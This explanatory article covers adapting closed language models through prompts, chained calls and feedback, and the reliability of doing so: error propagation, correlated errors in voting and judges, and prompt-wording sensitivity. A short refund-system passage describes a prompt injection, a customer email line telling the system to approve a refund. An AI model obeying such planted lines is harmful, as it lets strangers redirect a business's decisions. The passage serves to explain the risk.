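# Adapting a closed foundation model through prompts, chained calls and feedback: methods and reliability

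## What it means to adapt a model you can only query

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people use for many different tasks. The best known are language models, which take in text and return text. Several of the most capable are closed. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic send text to a model over the internet and receive its replies, but the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Engineers call this black-box access.

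A shop or a hospital that builds on a closed model needs it to do a particular job in a particular way. It cannot retrain the model, so it works from outside by writing instructions, splitting the job into several calls, and sending back criticism or test results so that the model can try again. This is faster and cheaper than training, and it often works. How reliably it works is harder to say, partly because the provider keeps making decisions about the model after the customer has finished building.

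### Levels of access

How much a developer can change a model depends on how much of it they can access. *BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box access. White-box access covers the weights and everything the model computes, so a developer can retrain all or part of it. Grey-box access covers only the model's output probabilities. A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Seeing these probabilities is enough for methods such as proxy-tuning, in which the developer trains a small open model on the task, measures how training changed its score for each token, and adds those changes to the large model's scores. With black-box access, the developer sees only the finished text.

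Query-only access rules out most of the eight broad uses of AI models listed in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Five of the uses need the model's weights, two mostly need them, and one does not.

The level of access can depend on a setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, when the model reasons before it answers, developers must drop temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token, and the options that return token probabilities. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra but not in GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's users get only text.

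Some providers also sell a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model that the customer can query without seeing its weights. Sun and colleagues object that the customer learns little about what the training changed, has to hand over data that may be confidential (health records are their example), and pays far more than for ordinary queries. OpenAI is phasing out the option. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. The reference page for its larger model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. A new OpenAI customer therefore has to do nearly all its adapting through the text it sends.

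A few methods work around the lack of access to the weights by training a small separate model. In Sun and colleagues' BBox-Adapter, the closed model proposes several candidate sentences, and a trained model of 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters scores them and keeps the best. The method therefore selects among the closed model's outputs rather than changing its input, as a prompt does. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) query the closed service for a single pass and use its answers to prepare a local model that then replaces it, though they tested this mostly on images.

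### Prompts, chains and feedback

A prompt is all the text sent to the model in one call. It can contain instructions, worked examples, the data to process, and a description of the answer's format, such as a fixed list of named fields that ordinary software can read. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) illustrates instructions and examples with translation. A developer can write an instruction to translate a sentence into French, or can show a few English sentences with their French versions and leave the last French line blank for the model to fill. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only for that call, and the developer has to send the instructions or examples again with the next one. Standing instructions usually go in a system prompt, a block of text placed before the user's text.

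Prompts can correct specific habits. GPT-6 Astra stops to ask questions more often than earlier models did, and OpenAI's guide includes a paragraph that developers can paste into the prompt if they would rather it carried on. Instruction files that the model loads as it works are also part of the prompt, and the guide warns that unclear or conflicting text in them can make the model stop early.

A chain is a sequence of calls in which the output of one becomes input to another. Wu, Terry and Cai introduced chaining under that name in work at Google in 2021 and 2022. They took the idea from crowdsourcing, where organisers had long split large jobs into small tasks for many workers. In their example, they wanted to make blunt feedback on a presentation friendlier and more concrete. A single call gave a bland result that did not offer suggestions for all three of the speaker's problems. A chain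 that listed the problems, produced suggestions for each and then wrote the paragraph covered all three. Most of the 20 people in their user study also did better with chains.

Wu and colleagues argued for chains partly because the models of the time, such as GPT-3, were poor at reasoning in several steps and accumulated errors in long texts. That argument is weaker now that current models can complete much longer tasks in a single call. The other part of the original case still holds, because a developer can inspect what passes between the steps of a chain, add a check there, or test a step separately.

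The links between chained calls can also fail. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on how people build chains, describes how a small edit to one prompt can change its output from short phrases to a numbered list that the next step cannot read. A poor answer early on can spoil everything after it. Such chains are now ordinary business software. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for staff questions about purchasing rules, which retrieves the relevant clauses, drafts an answer, passes the draft to a verifier and sends doubtful cases to a person. Xia, Zhu and colleagues worry that a draft based on thin evidence may reach the next step as plain text, with no record of the doubt.

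Feedback is criticism, a score, a test result or an error message that goes back to the model so it can try again. In the simplest kind, self-criticism, a second call asks the same model to find faults in its own draft. A fixed rule or another language model can score the draft instead. A tool can also return a result, such as an error message from running code or a record from a database. A database record can contradict the draft with a fact the model did not have, but self-criticism adds no outside facts, and whatever misled the model on the first call can mislead it again on the second. With any kind of feedback, the model may also change a right answer to a wrong one.

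### A system for refund requests

Suppose an online shop uses a chain of four calls to a closed model to handle refund requests by email. A customer writes that a kettle, bought on March 3 for £42, arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The first call extracts the order number, item, date, price and complaint. The second takes these facts and the shop's refund policy and returns a decision to pay, refuse, or pass the case to a member of staff. The third drafts a reply. The fourth checks the draft against the facts and the policy, and if it finds a fault, the draft goes back with a note describing it. The harness is the software around the model that assembles each prompt, stores the results and limits the number of retries.

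If the first call misreads £42 as £24, the wrong figure goes into the decision, the reply and the check. Unless the developer also gives the fourth call the original email, it won't detect the error, because the draft matches the facts it was given. The email comes from a stranger, who may add a line telling the system to approve the refund. If the model treats that line as an instruction, the shop has suffered a prompt injection.

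Wrong amounts are a realistic worry. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as airline customer-service agents in simulated conversations about refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

### Who controls what

The shop's developer writes the prompts, picks the worked examples, decides what each step passes on, and sets the rules for retries and for bringing in staff. The developer also chooses a model by name and sets whatever options the provider offers, but the provider controls everything else.

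That includes the weights and much of what surrounds them. Providers can place hidden instructions ahead of the customer's. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, one user who wanted fixed versions from OpenAI was content for such text to stay secret as long as the model's behaviour did not change. Providers can also add filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. Anthropic's reference page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, describes a setting that retries a refused request on another Claude model. A shop that used this setting might have a few emails answered by a model on which it had never tested its prompts.

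Providers also tune how long a model reasons. OpenAI's *Model release notes* report that the company accidentally shortened one reasoning setting in ChatGPT, its own app, in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. Developers who call a model directly can set the reasoning effort themselves.

The developer also cannot control the server's arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a server adds them can change the last digits of the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this small change may alter which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply can then differ. Rabanser and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but repeated runs of the same task still ended differently. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these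 things has changed. According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), most model developers were not open enough about model versions or about added components and filters.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with a name that lets a developer call it again. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. For example, requests for "gpt-5.6" currently go to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. A developer who uses an alias gets both improvements and regressions without changing any code. A contributor to the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes a 2023 passage in which OpenAI acknowledged that most of its measures had improved but some tasks might get worse, so it let customers pin a version.

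A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. A dated name such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101 does. But a news item, *Claude API model guide gets a new top tier*, reports that Anthropic's undated names also refer to fixed snapshots from Claude 4.6 onward. The only name OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra has no date.

Snapshots are also temporary. A developer with a dated version of GPT-5 mini in production asked on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Clarification needed*, whether the undated name would stay available after the dated version was shut down. OpenAI will shut down both on December 11, 2026, six months after giving notice. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers of Claude Opus 4.5 get 60 days' notice, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. Developers will eventually have to move their prompts to a model the prompts weren't written for.

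### What reliability means

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy measures capability, and that a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a statement of the system's operating conditions, and evidence that fits those conditions. For the shop's refund system, failure would have to include refunding the wrong amount, and probably also refunding the correct amount without a required identity check. Handing an unclear email to staff would count as a success.

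Two versions of the system might each get 90 emails in 100 right. One always fails on the same ten, all about purchases in foreign currency, so the shop can send those emails to staff and trust the rest. The other has about a one in ten chance of getting any given email wrong, so the shop can't tell which emails to send to staff, and a customer who writes twice may get two different answers.

The erratic version lacks consistency, which is how often the same request leads to the same outcome when repeated. Rabanser and colleagues separate this from robustness, which is whether performance survives changes that shouldn't matter. For example, a customer might write "I'd like my money back" instead of "please refund me", or the order database might return its fields in a different order. Predictability is whether anyone can tell beforehand which cases will go wrong, for instance from the confidence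 the model reports. A system that is correct on 80% of emails and reports 80% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use those figures to decide which emails to send to staff. Rabanser and colleagues also measure how severe the failures are and score this separately, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of model releases, the researchers found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Calibration improved noticeably, but consistency hardly changed. Most models still performed well when tools broke, yet many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. The evidence is narrower than the conclusion because it comes from two sets of tasks, each run with a single harness. The customer-service set has only 26 tasks, and the researchers tested no model from the GPT-6 family.

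Pan and colleagues also argue that whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, its owners should document the change and retest the parts it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. The shop can do this for its own changes, but not for changes at the provider that it never hears about.

### Which evidence answers which question

The shop can use theory to work out how errors would build up over four calls under stated assumptions, or what no prompt could achieve. It needs experiments to check whether those assumptions fit its model and its emails. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the wording of the policy or the number of retries, and keep everything else the same, so they can identify a cause, at least for the models and tasks they tested. Researchers can also send the same prompts to successive versions of a model to see whether its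 behaviour changed, but they can seldom establish why, because the provider may have altered several things at once.

Outside auditors test whether the model that answers is the one the customer asked for. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen in real use, and they often include a good account of how it happened. Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but not to compute failure rates, because the reports don't include the total amount of use in which the failures occurred. Researchers who study developers learn how people write, test and repair prompts, but this doesn't establish whether those habits make a refund system more accurate.

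## What theory predicts about prompts and chained calls

Suppose each of the four calls in the shop's refund system is right 99% of the time. If every call has to be right for the customer to get the right outcome, and if an error in one call makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chain succeeds 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 of the time, or about 96%. In general, a chain of N steps with an error rate of ε per step succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof, which needs little more than the rule for multiplying independent probabilities. Success falls quickly as the chain gets longer:

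| Success rate per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to argue that better models won't be enough for long business workflows, and that companies should run each step several times and take a vote. The arithmetic is right, but real chains often break its assumptions, so the actual result can be better or worse than it predicts.

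### When the steps are not independent

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps both succeed when a coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives one quarter, but both steps succeed together half the time. If one step instead succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still one quarter, but they never succeed together. A reported confidence of 50% would be accurate for each step in both cases, so a developer can't get the chain's reliability by multiplying the model's reported confidences either.

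A chain is more reliable than the product of its steps' success rates if the steps fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict, and less reliable if they do so less often. When ten steps each succeed on 99% of emails, the chain succeeds on 99% if all ten fail on the same emails and on 90% if no two fail on the same email, which is only slightly below the product of 90.4%. For 100 steps the limits are 99% and zero, so the product of 37% is a poor guide unless the developer knows how the errors are related.

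Positive correlation between the calls' errors is more likely, since a badly written email is hard for every call. If each step's error rate is held fixed, a cascade concentrates the errors in fewer outputs, so the chance of a fully correct output is higher than the product of the steps' success rates. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns of the opposite, that a cascade set off by one wrong assumption can push this chance below the product.

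Lin and colleagues also give a version of the formula that is exact however the steps depend on one another. It multiplies each step's success rate on the cases where every earlier step succeeded. To use it, the shop would grade its second call only on emails that the first call read correctly. If the developer instead grades decisions in the live system, some failures will come from a price that the first call misread, and multiplying the two rates will count that error twice. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found the plain product too low for both models they tested once runs went beyond a few steps.

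### Unequal error rates and repair

Unequal error rates make little difference to a short chain. If nine steps out of ten never fail and the tenth fails 10% of the time, the average success rate per step is 99%, and the chain succeeds 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% if every step had that average rate. The loss can be large in a longer chain. If one step in 100 always fails and the rest never do, the average is still 99% but the chain never succeeds. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors in language models concentrate at a few key tokens. If that also holds for chains, the developer should worry less about the number of steps and more about the few that are likely to fail. In the refund system, that is probably the decision rather than the polite reply.

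The formula also assumes that every failure is final. Suppose a check after each step catches half of the errors, and a retry always fixes them. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 61% of the time instead of 37%. But if the check also led the model to turn one correct result in 200 into a wrong one, the gain would disappear. Some errors need no repair. If the first call misdescribes the crack in the kettle but gets the price and date right, the shop may still pay the correct refund.

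### Several calls and a vote

If three independent calls answer a yes/no question and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. That is the chance that exactly two calls err (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%) plus the chance that all three do (0.1%). If the calls always err together, the error rate stays at 10% and the two extra calls are wasted. If they copy one another on 40% of questions and answer independently on the rest, it is 5.7%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* has a formula for majority voting that understates the error in the independent case. It would give 0.1%, which is the chance that all three calls are wrong.

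Patel and colleagues assume for their main result that errors are independent across calls, partly because each call uses a different random seed. They calculate that if each call has a 5% error rate, a majority of five calls would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the assumption within single models. They asked seven open models to judge, ten times per item, whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the question set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The effective number of independent votes among n votes with correlation ρ is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The largest model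 had 32 billion parameters and the task was narrow, so these figures may not carry over to a closed model reading refund emails.

Different seeds don't solve the problem because the calls still answer the same question. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that repeated answers can be independent for a given question and still be correlated across a set of questions, because some are easier for the model than others. More votes only make the model's most common answer more likely to win. On a yes/no question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three answers is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand is almost never right.

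The effective number of votes does not limit accuracy, though. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half of its yes/no questions and 95% of the time on the other half. The formula caps the effective votes at about 5.7, yet with enough calls the majority would be right on nearly every question, because each call is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. A general theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that voting leaves an error rate that extra votes can't remove only if something the voters share sometimes pushes their chance of being right below 50%. The theorem follows from the law of large numbers, but the shop can't use it to work out how many of its emails fall below 50%.

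Developers can try to make the errors differ. Giving each call a different reasoning strategy did not work for competition mathematics in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). Using different models helps only partly, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

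In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, just above the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

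The result was similar for legal questions with a fixed answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

The same reasoning applies to a call that checks another. Suppose that, among requests the shop should refuse, the decision call wrongly approves 10% and the checker would wrongly approve 5%. Both would approve 0.5% of these requests if their errors were independent, and 5% at worst. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula for the cases in between. If the two error rates are p and q, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the chance that both err is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).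 At a correlation of 0.3 this is 2.5%, five times the independent figure. Correlation therefore makes a check less useful, even though it makes a chain more likely to get every step right.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families, using judgments they read from the models' internal states. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that rate rose slightly. When a team chooses a checker, the model's accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

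### Why prompts with the same meaning get different answers

If a developer rewords the refund policy without changing its meaning, some of the model's decisions may change. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain this by treating the model as a mathematical function. Its input is the prompt, converted into a long list of numbers, and its output is the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The input is like a position on a map with thousands of directions instead of two, and the output is like the height of the ground there. A reworded prompt has a different position, so its height may differ too.

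If a hillside rises by at most 20 centimetres per metre, walking three metres changes the height by at most 60 centimetres, provided the slope stays the same. This estimate is a first-order expansion. Applied to prompts, it means that the scores of two wordings differ by at most the steepness times the distance between their positions. The two wordings are sure to get nearly the same score only if that product is small.

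A language model processes a prompt in layers. Liu and Chu found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the positions of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70. The steepness fell but did not reach zero. Typing errors moved a prompt's position furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. When Liu and Chu forced the two positions together at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which is their best evidence that the distance matters.

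The mathematics is weaker than this evidence. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the expansion is reliable only over short distances, but they apply it to prompts they have just shown to be far apart. A high limit also allows a large change but does not guarantee one. Liu and Chu contrast the language models with an image classifier that pulls similar pictures together, but they scaled the classifier's positions so that no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is impossible on that scale, so the two sets of distances are not comparable.

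In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead split the score into contributions from combinations of words. In their example, "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To measure the pair's effect, they hide words and record how the score changes. Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. The separate effects add up to 0.3, and the remaining 1.2 is the interaction. The same method works for larger groups, but ten words have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

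The researchers applied this to 50 open models and changed small details of the prompt, such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched between supporting the right answer and opposing it. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models were less sensitive if they were larger, trained to follow instructions, or given a worked example in the prompt. For most models, the first example made the biggest difference.

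The interactions add up to the model's score for any function, even a table of random numbers, because each interaction is defined as whatever the smaller ones leave over. The theorem stating this is therefore not good evidence that the interactions are the model's internal logic, although Qin and colleagues use it that way. Their better evidence is that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the scores, which would not happen with random numbers.

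A customer of a closed model cannot repeat either analysis if the service returns only text, as GPT-6 Astra does. Liu and Chu's method needs the weights. Qin and colleagues' method needs only the probability of the right answer for each partly hidden prompt, so a service that returned token probabilities could support it for short texts. The shop could still test some ideas from the papers by correcting typing errors in its templates, adding a worked example to the decision prompt, and trying several wordings even if the first two agree. Both papers studied open models, and Liu and Chu's largest had only 4 billion parameters, so the shop would have to check whether these changes help on its own emails.

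### Measuring error rates and dependence

The error rates used in the formulas have to come from another source. In *Less Is More* (2026), a tool-using agent built on the model Qwen 72B took an average of 4.8 steps and got 25.0% of its results right, against 58.3% for another method. The paper notes that 90% accuracy per step would give an overall success rate of roughly 59%. It calls this consistent with the gap between the methods, but acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate the cause. The 90% is an assumption, and 75% per step would also have fitted, since it gives a success rate of about 25%.

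To get real figures, the shop would have to grade every call on a sample of its own emails and record which calls fail on the same email. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. A call that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling 300 emails without a failure. Confirming that two such calls fail independently would take far more emails, because if independent, they would both fail on only about one email in 10,000.

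## Experiments that change only the wording or layout of a prompt

Suppose the shop's developer tests two layouts of the decision prompt, one with the labels "Email:" and "Decision:" and the other with "EMAIL" and "DECISION" without colons. Any employee would read them as the same instructions. If the model gets 450 of 500 test emails right with one layout and 400 with the other, and repeated runs of a single layout vary much less than that, the layout probably caused the difference.

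Researchers study prompt sensitivity through controlled experiments that change only features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. They use the term "spread" for the gap between the best and worst accuracy across a set of equivalent prompts. Researchers must also judge whether two prompts mean the same thing and whether an answer is correct, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from those two judgments.

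### Equivalent layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts. Its tool, FormatSpread, builds layouts from a set of rules called a grammar. The basic unit is a field, which has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. The rules can change the separator, the capitals in the label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, for example from (A) and (B) to I and II. They can't replace the label with another word, so "Passage:" is equivalent to "PASSAGE:" but not to "Text:".

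Testing every layout on every question would take too many model calls, so Sclar and colleagues treat the search as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best without wasting coins on the rest. Each layout is a machine, and its accuracy is the payout. FormatSpread tries a layout on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that layout's accuracy, and then favours the layouts most likely to be the best. It spends half its budget looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst. With 320 layouts and a budget of 51,200 answers per task, it came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the budget equally among the layouts came within four points.

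The study covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. A search of 320 layouts on GPT-3.5, a closed model, found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and cost less than $10 per task on average.

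The two medians are not comparable, though they look similar. A search of 320 layouts will find more extreme results than a sample of ten, and the researchers also scored GPT-3.5 more strictly, by checking whether its reply began with the right answer. The stricter scoring produced median spreads of 12 to 28 points on the open models. With 320 layouts and the more lenient scoring, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points. GPT-3.5 was therefore much steadier than the open models of its time, although it could still lose more than half its accuracy points, depending on the task.

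When one prompt layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The best layout for one model may therefore not be the best after a change of model. Making small improvements one after another is also not a dependable way to reach a good layout. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what random order would produce.

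In one example from Sclar and colleagues, the model has to identify the kind of stereotype in a short passage. Accuracy was 4% with a colon after each label and 83% without the colons. These scores used probability ranking, which counts the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, even if the model would have written something else. When Sclar and colleagues scored the model's written replies to the same two layouts, the result reversed, with 61% accuracy with colons and 33% without.

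### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods like these. They tested seven models, including the closed models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers conventionally, with probability ranking for multiple-choice questions and fixed matching rules for most of the others. Then they used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

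On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its average accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

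A likely reason is that a model trained for conversation tends to begin with something like "The correct answer is", so the probability it gives to "A" or "B" as the first word poorly predicts the answer it would have reached. Customers of a closed model receive the written reply, so this part of the reported sensitivity need not concern them.

Hua and colleagues also scored MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without a judge. They used rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and the results varied about as little as they did with the judge. The FormatSpread data partly support their case. A single small layout change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when the researchers matched the written reply exactly, but in 11% of cases when they used probability ranking. On the Falcon models, accuracy under exact matching depended almost entirely on whether the reply contained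 any permitted answer. But some sensitivity remained under probability ranking, and Hua and colleagues reject both scoring methods, so the older data don't show how much would remain under theirs.

A model judge is itself a prompted language model, so its verdicts may depend on the wording of its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade the same answers under five wordings of each instruction. For example, the models judged whether a response was understandable under one wording, and whether it was clear and easy to comprehend under another. The researchers measured agreement with the statistic kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.40 across the wordings, against 0.89 when a judge received identical instructions five times. It was 0.80 for human annotators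 who worked from the reworded instructions.

Agreement was lowest, at 0.28, when judges rated the general quality of open-ended replies. It was 0.47 when they compared an answer with a known correct one, and 0.69 when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence. Hua and colleagues used the second kind of judgment. They also got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge with a different judge, and human graders largely agreed with the judge, so their main finding probably holds. Low agreement is a greater concern for a shop that asks a judge whether its replies are "friendly".

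Some disagreement between wordings is noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a raw comparison of two wordings mixes this noise with the effect of the wording. Subasic and colleagues reduced the noise by setting the temperature almost to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement on identical instructions fell to 0.39, about as low as the agreement between different wordings. A developer who runs each wording once at that setting can't tell whether a difference comes from the wording or from noise. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the format of a judge's prompt moved the score by more than five points for one pair of judge and graded model, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6. The format effect did not generalise to a second pair.

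Combining verdicts from several wordings of a prompt helps. Subasic and colleagues found that doing this selectively gave 86% of the benefit of using all five wordings, at about twice the cost of a single verdict rather than five times.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 86% for ARC-Challenge, and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

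Hua and colleagues read this as confirmation that templates hardly matter. It could also mean that templates matter for individual questions, since more than a quarter of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed for Gemma-2, but its average barely moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes, although rounding on the server might explain a few.

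The measure behind the 73% figure is arguably too strict in one way and too lenient in another. With 12 templates, the answer to a question has many chances to change, and a single stray error makes the question count as unstable. But a question that the model gets wrong all 12 times counts as stable, which doesn't help anyone who needs the right answer.

Two wordings of the refund policy might be equally accurate overall but fail on different emails. The customer with the cracked kettle might get a refund under one wording and be refused under the other. A developer who compares only average accuracy would conclude that the wording made no difference. Comparing the decisions email by email takes no extra calls, and the emails on which the wordings disagree are worth having staff check.

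In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four open models, Sadrieh (2026) measured how much the effect of a wording depends on the question. Accuracy can vary because some wordings are better overall, because some questions are harder, or because a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, which statisticians call an interaction. On average, this interaction accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. It exceeded 70% on two tasks, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. If closed models behave the same way, choosing the wording with the highest average accuracy will leave most of the instability in place. Sadrieh nearly halved the instability by changing how the model learns from several wordings at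 once, but that requires access to the weights.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a related calculation. Let p be the share of wordings under which a model gets a particular question right. The total variance of right and wrong answers is then the sum of two parts:

- the variance of p from one question to another, which reflects how hard the questions are;
- the average of p(1 − p) over all questions, which reflects how often the wording changes the outcome.

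A model that is right 80% of the time has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If it gets the same 80% of questions right under every wording, p (the share of wordings under which it answers a given question correctly) is either 1 or 0, and the second part of the variance, which measures variation across wordings of the same question, is zero. If it gets every question right under 80% of the wordings, p is always 0.8 and the second part is the full 0.16. Average accuracy is the same in both cases. Romanou and colleagues found that the second part made up as much as half of the total for some models. They ran each prompt only once, so their figure also includes random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

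### Replies that software cannot read

Whether a formatting error is only a quirk of the scoring depends on who or what reads the output. A person who reads "My decision is to refund £42" knows what to do, and Hua and colleagues' judge would mark the reply as correct. But if the shop's payment software requires a field called "decision", it can't act on that reply.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much a model's score changes with the wrapper, the text around a question that specifies how to set out the answer. The study gave four open models 200 questions from each of seven tasks, with each question in five wrappers. One wrapper called for the answer alone, for example, and another for JSON, a common format of named fields. Each combination ran five times, which gave 140,000 replies. The average gap between a model's best and worst wrapper was 76 points for Phi-4, 55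 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

Most of the gap came from replies that the scoring program could not read. When the wrapper asked for only JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a code fence. The program could read 2.8% of its replies in that wrapper, and 0.7% were correct. Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, a rise of ten percentage points in readable replies was associated with a rise of about eight points in accuracy, after controlling for differences in all three.

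That link comes partly from Mehta's scoring, which counts every unreadable reply as wrong. The study also stopped each reply after 24 tokens, which may have cut off some answers in the wrapper that asked for reasoning first. A few lines of code to strip the extra punctuation might have made many of Phi-4's replies readable. The failure was still real, since a developer without that code would have had a system that almost never worked.

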